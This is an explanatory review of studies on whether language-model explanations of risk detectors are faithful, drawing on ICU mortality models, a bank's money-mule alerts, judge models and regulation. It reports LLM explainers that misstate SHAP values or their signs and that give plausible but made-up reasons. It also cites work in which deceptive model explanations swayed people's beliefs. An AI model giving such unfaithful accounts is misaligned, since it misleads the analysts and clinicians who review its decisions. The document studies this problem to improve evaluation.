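Expert grades are useful only if they depend on the text and not just on the reader. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, tested this with explanations of predicted deaths in intensive care. Their method divides a prediction model's internal calculations into concepts, each covering a few measurements over a period of time. A concept might be rising creatinine and urea between hours 18 and 30, labelled by a language model as worsening kidney injury.

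For each of 50 patient episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one explanation from the five most important concepts and another from the 75 most important individual readings, according to a standard attribution method. Four hospital specialists, each with at least ten years of experience, judged which text better identified clinical concepts, which was more useful for deciding what to do next, and which better represented the analysis behind it, with ties allowed. Yeo and colleagues call the last question faithfulness. The specialists could see the analyses when they answered it, so it measures agreement with the evidence record.

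GPT-4o judged the same pairs. In the table, each set of votes gives the number of episodes for the text based on concepts, the text based on readings, and ties:

| | Clinical concepts | Usefulness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of specialists | 39 / 4 / 7 | 23 / 9 / 18 | 4 / 4 / 42 |
| Judge model | 33 / 15 / 2 | 32 / 18 / 0 | 15 / 11 / 24 |
| Agreement between two specialists | 53% | 48% | 36% |
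| Agreement expected by chance | 51% | 36% | 40% |
| Fleiss kappa | 0.04 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

*Fleiss kappa* measures how much more often raters agree than they would by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P$ is the share of rater pairs that agree on a case, and $P_e$ is the share expected if the raters gave the same answers overall but distributed them over the cases at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

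On faithfulness, the four specialists gave 200 answers, of which 22% favoured the concepts, 23.5% favoured the readings and 54.5% were ties. Two random answers would match with a probability of

$$0.22^2 + 0.235^2 + 0.545^2 \approx 0.40$$

The published kappa of −0.06 implies that two specialists agreed about 36% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from ties, which one specialist called in 45 of the 50 cases and another never called.

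Yeo and colleagues attribute the low kappas partly to such habits. They point out that on the question about concepts, two specialists agreed 68% of the time when neither chose a tie. But more than three quarters of these non-tied choices favoured the text based on concepts, so random answers in the same proportions would agree about 65% of the time. Ties therefore explain little of the disagreement on this question.

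A clear majority can coexist with a kappa near zero. If each specialist ignored the texts and chose at random, favouring the concepts two thirds of the time, the majority would usually favour the concepts, but the specialists would agree on individual patients only by chance. The real specialists did read the texts, and their votes are decent evidence that they generally preferred one kind of explanation, but poor evidence that the explanation for any particular patient was better.

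The labels may account for much of this preference. When Yeo and colleagues removed the concepts' names and descriptions, the judge model's vote on clinical concepts went from 33–15 to 24–23, with the rest tied. They didn't repeat this test with the specialists. A name like "acute kidney injury" makes an explanation sound more like medical reasoning, but another language model, not the prediction model, supplied the name after seeing examples from many patients.

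Making an explanation more readable can make it less faithful. Yeo and colleagues encouraged each concept to use measurements from a single organ system. Without this rule, the share of concepts with at least two measurements from the same system fell from 92% to 37%, and many concepts became hard to name. But removing the most important readings then changed the predictions more (the average effect rose from 0.149 to 0.184), which suggests that the concepts formed without the rule better identified what the model had used.

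The judge model favoured the same text as the specialists on concepts and usefulness. It leaned slightly towards the concepts on faithfulness, while the specialists split 4–4. Its agreement with individual specialists on particular cases was close to chance on all three questions (average kappas between −0.03 and 0.08). A hospital could perhaps use such a judge to compare two explanation methods over many patients, but not to decide which patients' explanations a doctor should distrust.

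### What expertise does not reveal

A doctor who reads a patient's data and an explanation knows which factors usually matter for such a patient, but can only guess which ones determined this detector's output. An explainer that receives only the data and the output also has to guess.

Roller and colleagues' study shows that a model can base its predictions on very different information than doctors do. The physicians mostly cited lab values, diseases and medication. The prediction model used some of the same lab values, but also the number of lab values from the last 60 days and the number of days since the last one. These features may make sense, since a doctor who is worried about a patient orders more tests. Body size was the most frequent reason for the model's individual predictions, though Roller and colleagues considered it irrelevant. A faithful explanation would have to mention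 these features, and would therefore score lower when compared with the physicians' texts.

Readers who understand the subject can still misjudge what a model relied on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used school maths problems that any educated adult can solve. They showed 80 people the sentences a language model had written while working on a problem, with one sentence marked. The participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences would change the marked one if it were removed from the text.

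Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and the most popular answer was right for only 40% of the questions. Participants were right 38% of the time for sentences by DeepSeek-R1 and 21% of the time for sentences by Qwen 3.

The test was harsh in one respect: it counted effects on wording, which participants may have missed while looking for sentences that mattered to the solution. In a published example, the correct answer is a filler sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. Deleting it changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed how the model solved the problem. The result still gives good reason to doubt that a doctor could read a model's reasoning about a patient and see which sentences affected the verdict.

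Experts do better when they have the evidence record and know how to read it. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) asked 9 AI specialists and 11 laypeople to rate answers to questions about credit and diabetes predictions. Each question had one answer from a fixed template and one from an OpenAI language model. The raters also saw the information that the answers should reflect.

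| Average rating for factual correctness, out of 5 | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Laypeople, all answers | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| AI specialists, answers about SHAP values | 4.55 | 2.35 |
| Laypeople, answers about SHAP values | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Feustel and colleagues reversed the direction of a chart of SHAP values to make it easier for laypeople, and the language model sometimes misread it. The specialists marked these answers down heavily. The laypeople also rated them lower, but that difference could have been due to chance, and they still preferred the language model's answers about SHAP values to the template's. Overall, both groups found the language model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the template's.

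The specialists' knowledge of AI probably helped them here more than knowledge of lending or medicine would have. But even they hardly agreed on which individual answers were correct. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.018, even though Feustel and colleagues calculated it from the three specialists who agreed most. For answers about SHAP values, it was 0.295. A program can check claims about numbers in a table more consistently than a panel can.

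### Judge models in place of experts

Recognising a good explanation may be easier for a language model than writing one. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) tested this on 500 artificial time series, each with a question such as whether the series contains an anomaly and how large it is. Six models wrote answers, which a person graded against the data. The models then judged three ready-made answers to each question: one correct, one with the right pattern but wrong numbers, and one wrong.

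| Model | Wrote a correct answer | Picked the correct answer from three | Graded a single answer correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 13% | 56% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| Guessing | – | 33% | 33% |

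Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that language models are much more reliable as judges than as writers. The better models' results support this, but a model writing an explanation has no list of options to choose from. Llama and Claude 3 Haiku did about as well as guessing when grading single answers, so neither showed useful skill as a judge in this comparison.

The wording of the ready-made answers also gave clues, because Sivalingam and colleagues wrote the wrong ones in longer, more hedged language to make them seem plausible. A judge that rejected the wordiest answer and guessed between the other two would be right half the time, and only the top three models in the table clearly beat that. These clues won't be as useful in a bank, where an unfaithful explanation can be as short and confident as a faithful one.

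Written answers were also graded strictly. Qwen's description of a change in volatility correctly said that the series had become steadier, but it was marked wrong because it put the change at step 34 instead of 45 and gave no standard deviations. None of the models wrote more than 4% of these answers correctly, yet they picked the correct one 36% to 62% of the time. Some of this gap exists because it is hard for a model to calculate a standard deviation without a tool, and an ordinary program could do that calculation for it.

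Judge models also tend to report errors in good texts and score incomplete ones too highly. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) replaced one step in each of 450 human-checked, step-by-step maths solutions with a plausible but illogical one. Their three judge models detected an error in 88% to 94% of the altered solutions, but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. The judges also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions.

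Such false alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 explanations contain an error. A judge with the same rates as o4-mini, the best of the three overall, would flag 47 of the 50, but also 384 of the 950 good explanations. Only about one flag in nine would be right, so someone would have another queue of mostly false alarms to check. Explanations of payments are shorter than maths solutions, so the rates could be quite different, but the bank should still test its judge on good explanations as well as bad ones.

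Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from solutions to test whether judges notice gaps. Even with 70% of the middle steps missing, the judges rated the solutions' completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average, apparently because the remaining steps looked coherent enough. An explanation that omits half the detector's reasons could easily get a good grade in the same way, unless the judge or a program compares it with the full list of SHAP values.

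*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) has a language model use the explanation to predict the explained model's behaviour, as in Mayne, Kang and colleagues' test, rather than grade the text. The faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. Persuasive wording alone doesn't raise this score, but unlike Mayne, Kang and colleagues' measure of gain, it also counts predictions that would have been right without the explanation.

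### Which labels need an expert

Different questions about an explanation call for different kinds of label:

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the numbers, directions and order match the record? | A program with the evidence record |
| Does the text omit any of the main attributions? | A program with the evidence record |
| Did the stated reasons affect the decision? | Changed inputs and a rerun of the detector |
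| Was the stated cause the real one? | A confirmed outcome, such as a DNA match, or else an expert |
| Does the medical or financial interpretation make sense? | An expert |
| Can the reader act on it? | The people who will use it |

INCLAIR's audit covers the first of these questions, so its experts can focus on interpretation. An expert might have to decide whether an unusual pattern in a steroid profile fits doping, an illness or a medicine. A bank investigator might have to decide whether 14 new payees in a week suggest a money mule or somebody renovating a flat. Several experts should answer each such question, at least at first, so that the bank can find out whether they agree.

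People without specialist training can sometimes check a text against its data. For *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), the researchers labelled the factual accuracy of texts in Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany that none of them spoke. They could do this because they knew Czech and Slovak, which are similar. They used 540 labels to tune a judge model's prompt and another 108 to test the final version. A judge model therefore still needs human labels, although people may have to provide them only once for each task and judge.

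Published figures on expert time are scarce. In Roller and colleagues' study, eight physicians each assessed 30 patients, with up to half an hour per patient. They therefore spent at most 120 hours on 720 explanations, or ten minutes per explanation, including the time to read the patient's history and estimate the risk. The explanations averaged only 19 words. At half an hour per profile, the 305 reports in the guarantee for INCLAIR's eleven candidates would take one expert about 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks.

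Lay readers cost much less. Levy and colleagues paid 80 participants £11 an hour for a test of about an hour, plus bonuses for the best scores. That is roughly £1,000 for 4,000 answers, or 25 pence each, excluding any recruitment fees. Rahman and Maass call expert explanations costly but give neither hours nor prices, so a laboratory copying INCLAIR would have to time its own experts on a few profiles before setting a budget.

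## Explanations in use in banks and hospitals

Three full-time analysts at the bank OCBC read the explanations as part of their job. Zhang and colleagues report on the system's first month of use, but several things changed at the bank at once, so it is hard to tell what difference the explanations made.

### Money mule alerts at OCBC

The language model that writes the texts runs on one graphics card inside the bank, so customers' data never leave the bank. It receives only the ten largest SHAP values for each customer. Zhang and colleagues write that the prompt forbids it to cite any other feature or to speculate beyond the data, but the prompt printed in their appendix doesn't include this ban. The bank may have added it later, or the appendix may omit that part of the prompt.

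Because the text can mention only ten features, a good part of a customer's score may come from features it leaves out. Across the bank's customers, the 15 most influential features account for only about 46% of the total attribution. The ten largest for a particular customer could cover more than that, because each customer has a different top ten.

To choose a model, OCBC had evaluators rate three of them on 20 alerts, without knowing which model had written which text. The ratings run from 1 to 5:

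| | GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known mule behaviour | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Ready to use in an analyst's report | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Red flags per alert | 2.80 | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

OCBC chose GPT-OSS, which was the most accurate model and the fastest. It was fast because it uses only a fraction of its parameters for each word and writes shorter texts. Its weak point was completeness. Gemma listed the most red flags but had the lowest completeness score, so a longer list evidently didn't necessarily include the signals an analyst would expect.

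All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test didn't cover texts about honest customers, whom a fluent list of red flags could harm most. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many evaluators there were or how well they agreed.

The most common errors were misread credit-to-debit ratios and exaggerated SHAP values, some of them ten times too large. OCBC's SHAP values are on the log-odds scale, like those in the worked transaction, so a value of 0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by about 1.4. If the text reports 3.4 instead, the implied factor is about 30, which makes a minor feature look almost decisive. A program could catch this error by comparing the number in the text with the record.

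The ratio errors are harder to catch because the quoted number can be correct. A credit-to-debit ratio is the money coming into an account divided by the money going out. It is close to 1 for a mule who forwards everything. A ratio of 5 means that most of the money has stayed in the account, so it would be wrong to call it a sign of rapid forwarding.

Zhang and colleagues print two of the texts that analysts received, and each contains a doubtful passage. One states that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that somebody may be misusing established accounts. The figure may be the customer's age, which the detector stores as days since birth. If so, the model misreported the customer's age as the age of the account.

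The other text counts a "relatively low total transaction value" against the customer. According to the paper, low transaction activity generally lowers SHAP values, which makes a customer look safer, so the text may have reversed the sign. Without the SHAP values for that customer, nobody outside the bank can check this. The researchers seem to make the same mistake in their discussion, where they take the lower SHAP values to mean that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule.

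The analysts confirmed both customers as mules. They liked the texts and said they helped them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible before opening a full investigation, and drew their attention to warning signs outside the transactions that they didn't usually monitor. Some alerts involving little money now go on a watch list for a few weeks, because such accounts often become fraudulent in that time. The paper contains no measurements of how long the analysts took with and without the texts.

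### Why the 89% is about the detector

Analysts confirmed 61% of alerts under the bank's old rules and 89% with the new system, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. That works out at about 129 confirmed mules a month before and 269 after, with false alerts down from about 82 to 33. (The paper also describes analysts reviewing 100 cases a week for four weeks, which makes 400, and gives the same 89% for those.)

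This is a large improvement, but it mainly reflects the new detector, because the text can't change who is in the queue. In a test on past cases, 91% of the customers who scored above the threshold were mules. The detector alone could therefore produce a rate of about 89%.

The text could still affect the 89% by influencing the analysts, whose verdicts determine which alerts count as confirmed. If a persuasive text led them to confirm some doubtful cases, the rate would rise without the bank catching any more mules. Their verdicts also go back into the training data, so the next version of the detector would be trained on these mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the texts may influence analysts' judgement, and the bank doesn't act against a customer on the basis of a text alone.

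The bank could isolate the effect of the text by keeping the new detector and randomly showing analysts the score alone, the score with a SHAP chart, or the score with a text. It would compare the time analysts took and the errors they made. Someone who hadn't read the text, such as a second investigator, would have to establish which customers really were mules.

The false alerts matter most in such a trial, because an analyst who confirmed everything would already be right 89% of the time. Suppose analysts wrongly confirm 20% of honest customers without a text and 40% with one. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

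$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.2\times0.8+0.4\times0.6)}{(0.4-0.2)^2} \approx 78$$

honest customers. With 33 false alerts a month split between two groups, the trial would take almost five months. The bank could speed it up by adding customers whom investigators had already cleared to the queue.

### Time savings that banks and vendors report

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO) says AI agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by Nasdaq Verafin, which supplies the agents, reports the same 50% reduction for sanctions alerts and for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that banks make on riskier customers. The case study doesn't explain how the bank measured the reduction.

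A saving of that size is believable, since investigators used to collect the information by hand from several systems. But an agent that fetches the right documents saves time even if it doesn't explain why a detector raised the alert. An investigator who accepts a wrong summary also finishes sooner, so the bank would need to publish error rates as well as times.

According to Cross (2026), in *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*, another vendor, Castellum.AI, says its agents can resolve up to 95% of certain money-laundering alerts and reduce review time by 83%. An unfaithful explanation could be a more serious problem there than at OCBC. If an agent closes an alert by itself, no analyst will have looked at the case, and the agent's explanation may be the main record of the reasons.

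### Intensive care reports in Taiwan

In *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, Yeh, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe what they call a feasibility study, carried out at National Taiwan University Hospital, of a design much like OCBC's. They used old records of intensive care patients in Boston, and no doctor used the system to treat patients. A detector estimated each patient's risk of dying in intensive care, and GPT-4o wrote a report that interpreted the risk factors and recommended examinations, treatment and follow-up.

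The researchers varied both the prompt and the information in it for 120 patients, which gave 1,080 reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded them on 25 questions about their quality, for a total of up to 100 points:

| Prompt | Patient data only | Plus predicted risk | Plus risk and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 68.4 | 68.8 | 69.8 |
| Detailed | 72.3 | 73.1 | 77.6 |
| Detailed, over five turns | 88.6 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

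Adding the predicted risk and the SHAP values raised the scores by 1.2 to 5.3 points, while replacing the simple prompt with the five-turn version raised them by about 20. A hospital that wants thorough reports should therefore work on the prompt first.

The same table shows why these scores don't measure faithfulness. With the five-turn prompt, GPT-4o scored 88.6 when given neither the detector's output nor its SHAP values, and only 1.2 points more when given both. The score measures whether a report is good clinical writing, which a doctor may also want, but it wouldn't show whether the report misstated why the detector raised the alarm.

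Yeh and colleagues compared their judge model, Claude, with six clinicians, who worked in panels of three and scored 90 reports. Claude's average scores agreed with theirs almost perfectly (an intraclass correlation of 0.979, where 1 is complete agreement). Much of this agreement probably comes from mixing the three prompts, which produced reports of very different quality. In the later experiment, with risk and SHAP values included, differences between prompts accounted for about 92% of the variation in scores. If the 90 reports varied in the same way, a judge that recognised only which prompt had produced each report could reach a correlation of about 0.96. The agreement is therefore good evidence that Claude can compare prompts, but much weaker evidence that it can identify a bad report among 30 from the same prompt.

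The researchers also compared eight models on another 360 patients. A judge model scored GPT-5 mini highest, at 96.0, and GPT-OSS, the model OCBC uses, second, at 93.4. OCBC's evaluators gave GPT-OSS only 2.90 out of 5 for completeness. The tasks and graders were different, so the two results don't contradict each other, but a high score from a judge model doesn't show that a hospital's own staff would be satisfied. Staff might also object to the length, since GPT-4o produced about 3,200 tokens, or roughly 2,400 words, per patient. The study didn't test whether a doctor on a ward round would read that much.

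### How readers respond to wrong predictions

Readers generally find these texts convincing. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), more than 90% of a general audience found narratives based on SHAP values convincing, and 83% of data scientists said they would probably use them to explain a model to such an audience. These results are evidence that the narratives are plausible, but they do not measure whether the narratives improve readers' decisions. Researchers can measure that directly by giving people predictions that are sometimes wrong.

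Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested how explanations from a language model affect people's decisions, using 320 participants recruited online. Each participant judged 20 cases, deciding either whether an American earned more than a certain income or whether a student passed a course. GPT-4o made a prediction for each case, and about 70% of its predictions were correct. One group saw only the prediction. The other three also saw GPT-4o's explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

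The explanations didn't measurably change accuracy, but they made people follow the AI more often. The increase was clearest for the neutral style, while the extreme style seems to have put some people off. An exploratory analysis found that participants also followed GPT-4o's wrong predictions more often, and in some conditions this increase was at least as large as the one for correct predictions. The result needs repeating, but it would explain how people could rely on the AI more without becoming more accurate.

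Suppose the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a reader without explanations follows 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. She gets 56 cases right by following the AI and 12 by rejecting its wrong predictions, for a total of 68. If explanations raise the two rates to 84% and 70%, she gets 58.8 + 9 = 67.8 right, almost the same number.

In a queue like OCBC's, where 89 of 100 alerts are right, the same change would raise her accuracy from about 76% to 78%. But the share of honest customers whose alerts she wrongly confirmed would also rise, from 60% to 70%. A bank that measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, and might never notice the increase in wrongly confirmed alerts.

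The explanations in *Tell Me a Story!* and at OCBC came from SHAP values, whereas Marusich and colleagues used self-explanations. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested SHAP-based explanations on Japanese crowdworkers. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They gave an initial answer, read advice from one or more AI systems that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. GPT-4o wrote each explanation from the three features with the largest SHAP values, and participants had to identify the features mentioned in the text so that they couldn't skip it.

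The table shows how often participants who had started with the right answer kept it when the advice, or most of it, was wrong:

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, wrong | 49% | 73% | 56% |
| Three AIs, all wrong | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Three AIs, two wrong | 60% | 75% | 65% |

In the income task, a single wrong AI adviser led people to abandon a correct answer about half the time, and three that agreed on the wrong answer did so much more often. One dissenting AI was enough to undo this effect, presumably because there were only two possible answers, so the dissenter agreed with the participant. Since every participant received explanations, the experiment can't separate their persuasive effect from that of the predictions alone.

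If a bank had three language models write explanations from the same SHAP values, an analyst might mistake their agreement for three independent opinions, although all their information about the detector came from a single source. The bank would do better to have one of the models argue that the customer is honest.

### Texts that reassure

*Quality Without Usefulness* comes closest to anomaly detection, because some of its input data were deliberately corrupted. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for human readers and judged whether they could rely on a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In half the cases, the researchers replaced the figures for previous weeks with values far too low in winter or far too high in summer. The forecasting model and SHAP then ran on the corrupted data as usual, and the explainer described the resulting SHAP values.

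The share of forecasts from corrupted data that the readers recognised as unreliable fell from 30% without explanations to 15% with them. The explanations described the SHAP values faithfully but presented absurd inputs as if they made sense, which falsely reassured the readers.

The explanations apparently made readers more trusting of forecasts in general, without making them worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. The share of normal forecasts that readers called reliable rose from 95% to 98% with the explanations. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of the answer "reliable" roughly tripled for both normal and unreliable forecasts. The researchers conclude that the explanations reduced readers' ability to flag unreliable forecasts, but a general increase in trust is a simpler account and fits their figures at least as well. If so, a bank could partly compensate by telling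 analysts to question more alerts, which wouldn't work if the explanations had destroyed their ability to see the difference.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that what a text says may hardly matter for this trust. The readers rated their confidence at 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one, and 3.90 with one about a different week. The increase with the wrong text narrowly missed statistical significance, and the readers were language models, which may react differently from people. The test would be easy to repeat with analysts, and any who became just as confident after reading an explanation about another customer can't have been checking the text against the evidence.

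The researchers suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation. This seems sensible, since explaining SHAP values faithfully does not require checking the data behind them, unless someone asks for that check.

In most of these experiments, readers see a wrong prediction with an explanation that supports it. Fewer experiments test a wrong explanation of a sound decision, though unfaithful explanations are often of this kind. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. In the rescue robot study, readers couldn't reliably identify the false statements in an explanation.

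Professional investigators may be harder to mislead than crowdworkers because they can check a claim against the customer's file, but their queue of cases may leave little time for checking. *Quality Without Usefulness* cites an experiment by Jesus and colleagues (2021) in which attributions from SHAP and a similar method led to less accurate decisions than the raw data alone. Expertise doesn't guarantee reliable judgments of faithfulness either, since hospital specialists disagreed about which texts were faithful even with the evidence in front of them.

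### What the rules ask for

Zhang and colleagues cite US guidance from 2011 as one reason banks need to explain their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced that guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement specifically about models for detecting money laundering.

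The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other AI models. If a large US bank copied OCBC's system, the guidance would cover the detector but not the language model that explains it. FNBO, with $34.6 billion in assets, is above the threshold, but the guidance does not cover its AI agents.

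Even for a detector, the guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one regulator as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) adds that regulators can still criticise a bank if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators also plan to request information about generative and agentic AI, and CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described this request as planned in July. For now, then, the guidance sets no standard for judging a fluent explanation.

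*SCAFDS* (Uddin, 2026) describes a prototype that drafts the suspicious activity reports US banks must file. It presents the prototype as supporting compliance with the 2011 guidance, which the regulators had withdrawn by the time the paper appeared. The prototype is meant to tie every statement to a number from the detector, but only 60% of the statements in its reports could be traced to a number above the required threshold. An investigator would have to find another source for the remaining 40% or delete them.

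Cross reports that the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect on December 2, 2027, and that Castellum.AI designed its product with the Act's explainability requirements in mind. These requirements may not apply to such alerts. The Act as adopted in 2024 classifies credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, and a bank would need legal advice on whether its money-laundering checks fall under that exception. For many high-risk systems, including credit scoring, the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. If someone asked for an explanation of a credit decision, a well-written text that named factors which barely affected their score would be a poor answer.

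US rules on clinical software come closer to addressing faithfulness. The US Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), interprets a 2016 law that exempts some software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one condition for the exemption is that the software must be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

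An unfaithful explanation can mislead the person who reviews a detector's output. If a detector flags a patient because of her age but the explanation cites her lactate level, the doctor reviews a reason that the detector didn't use. The doctor may check the lactate, find that it is high, and become more confident in the flag without having seen the actual reason for it.

According to Frier Levitt, a law firm, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the required inputs and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A paragraph about one patient's risk factors supplies almost none of this information, even if it is faithful. A manufacturer could also supply all of it without measuring faithfulness, and still use a language model that produces made-up reasons for individual alerts.

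The FDA will probably regulate software that raises urgent alarms about patients as a medical device, even if every explanation is faithful, because the doctor may have no time to check one. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, software for time-critical decisions might not give a professional the chance to review its basis independently. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will consider how automated the software is. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", but an alarm about a patient whose oxygen is falling would presumably qualify.
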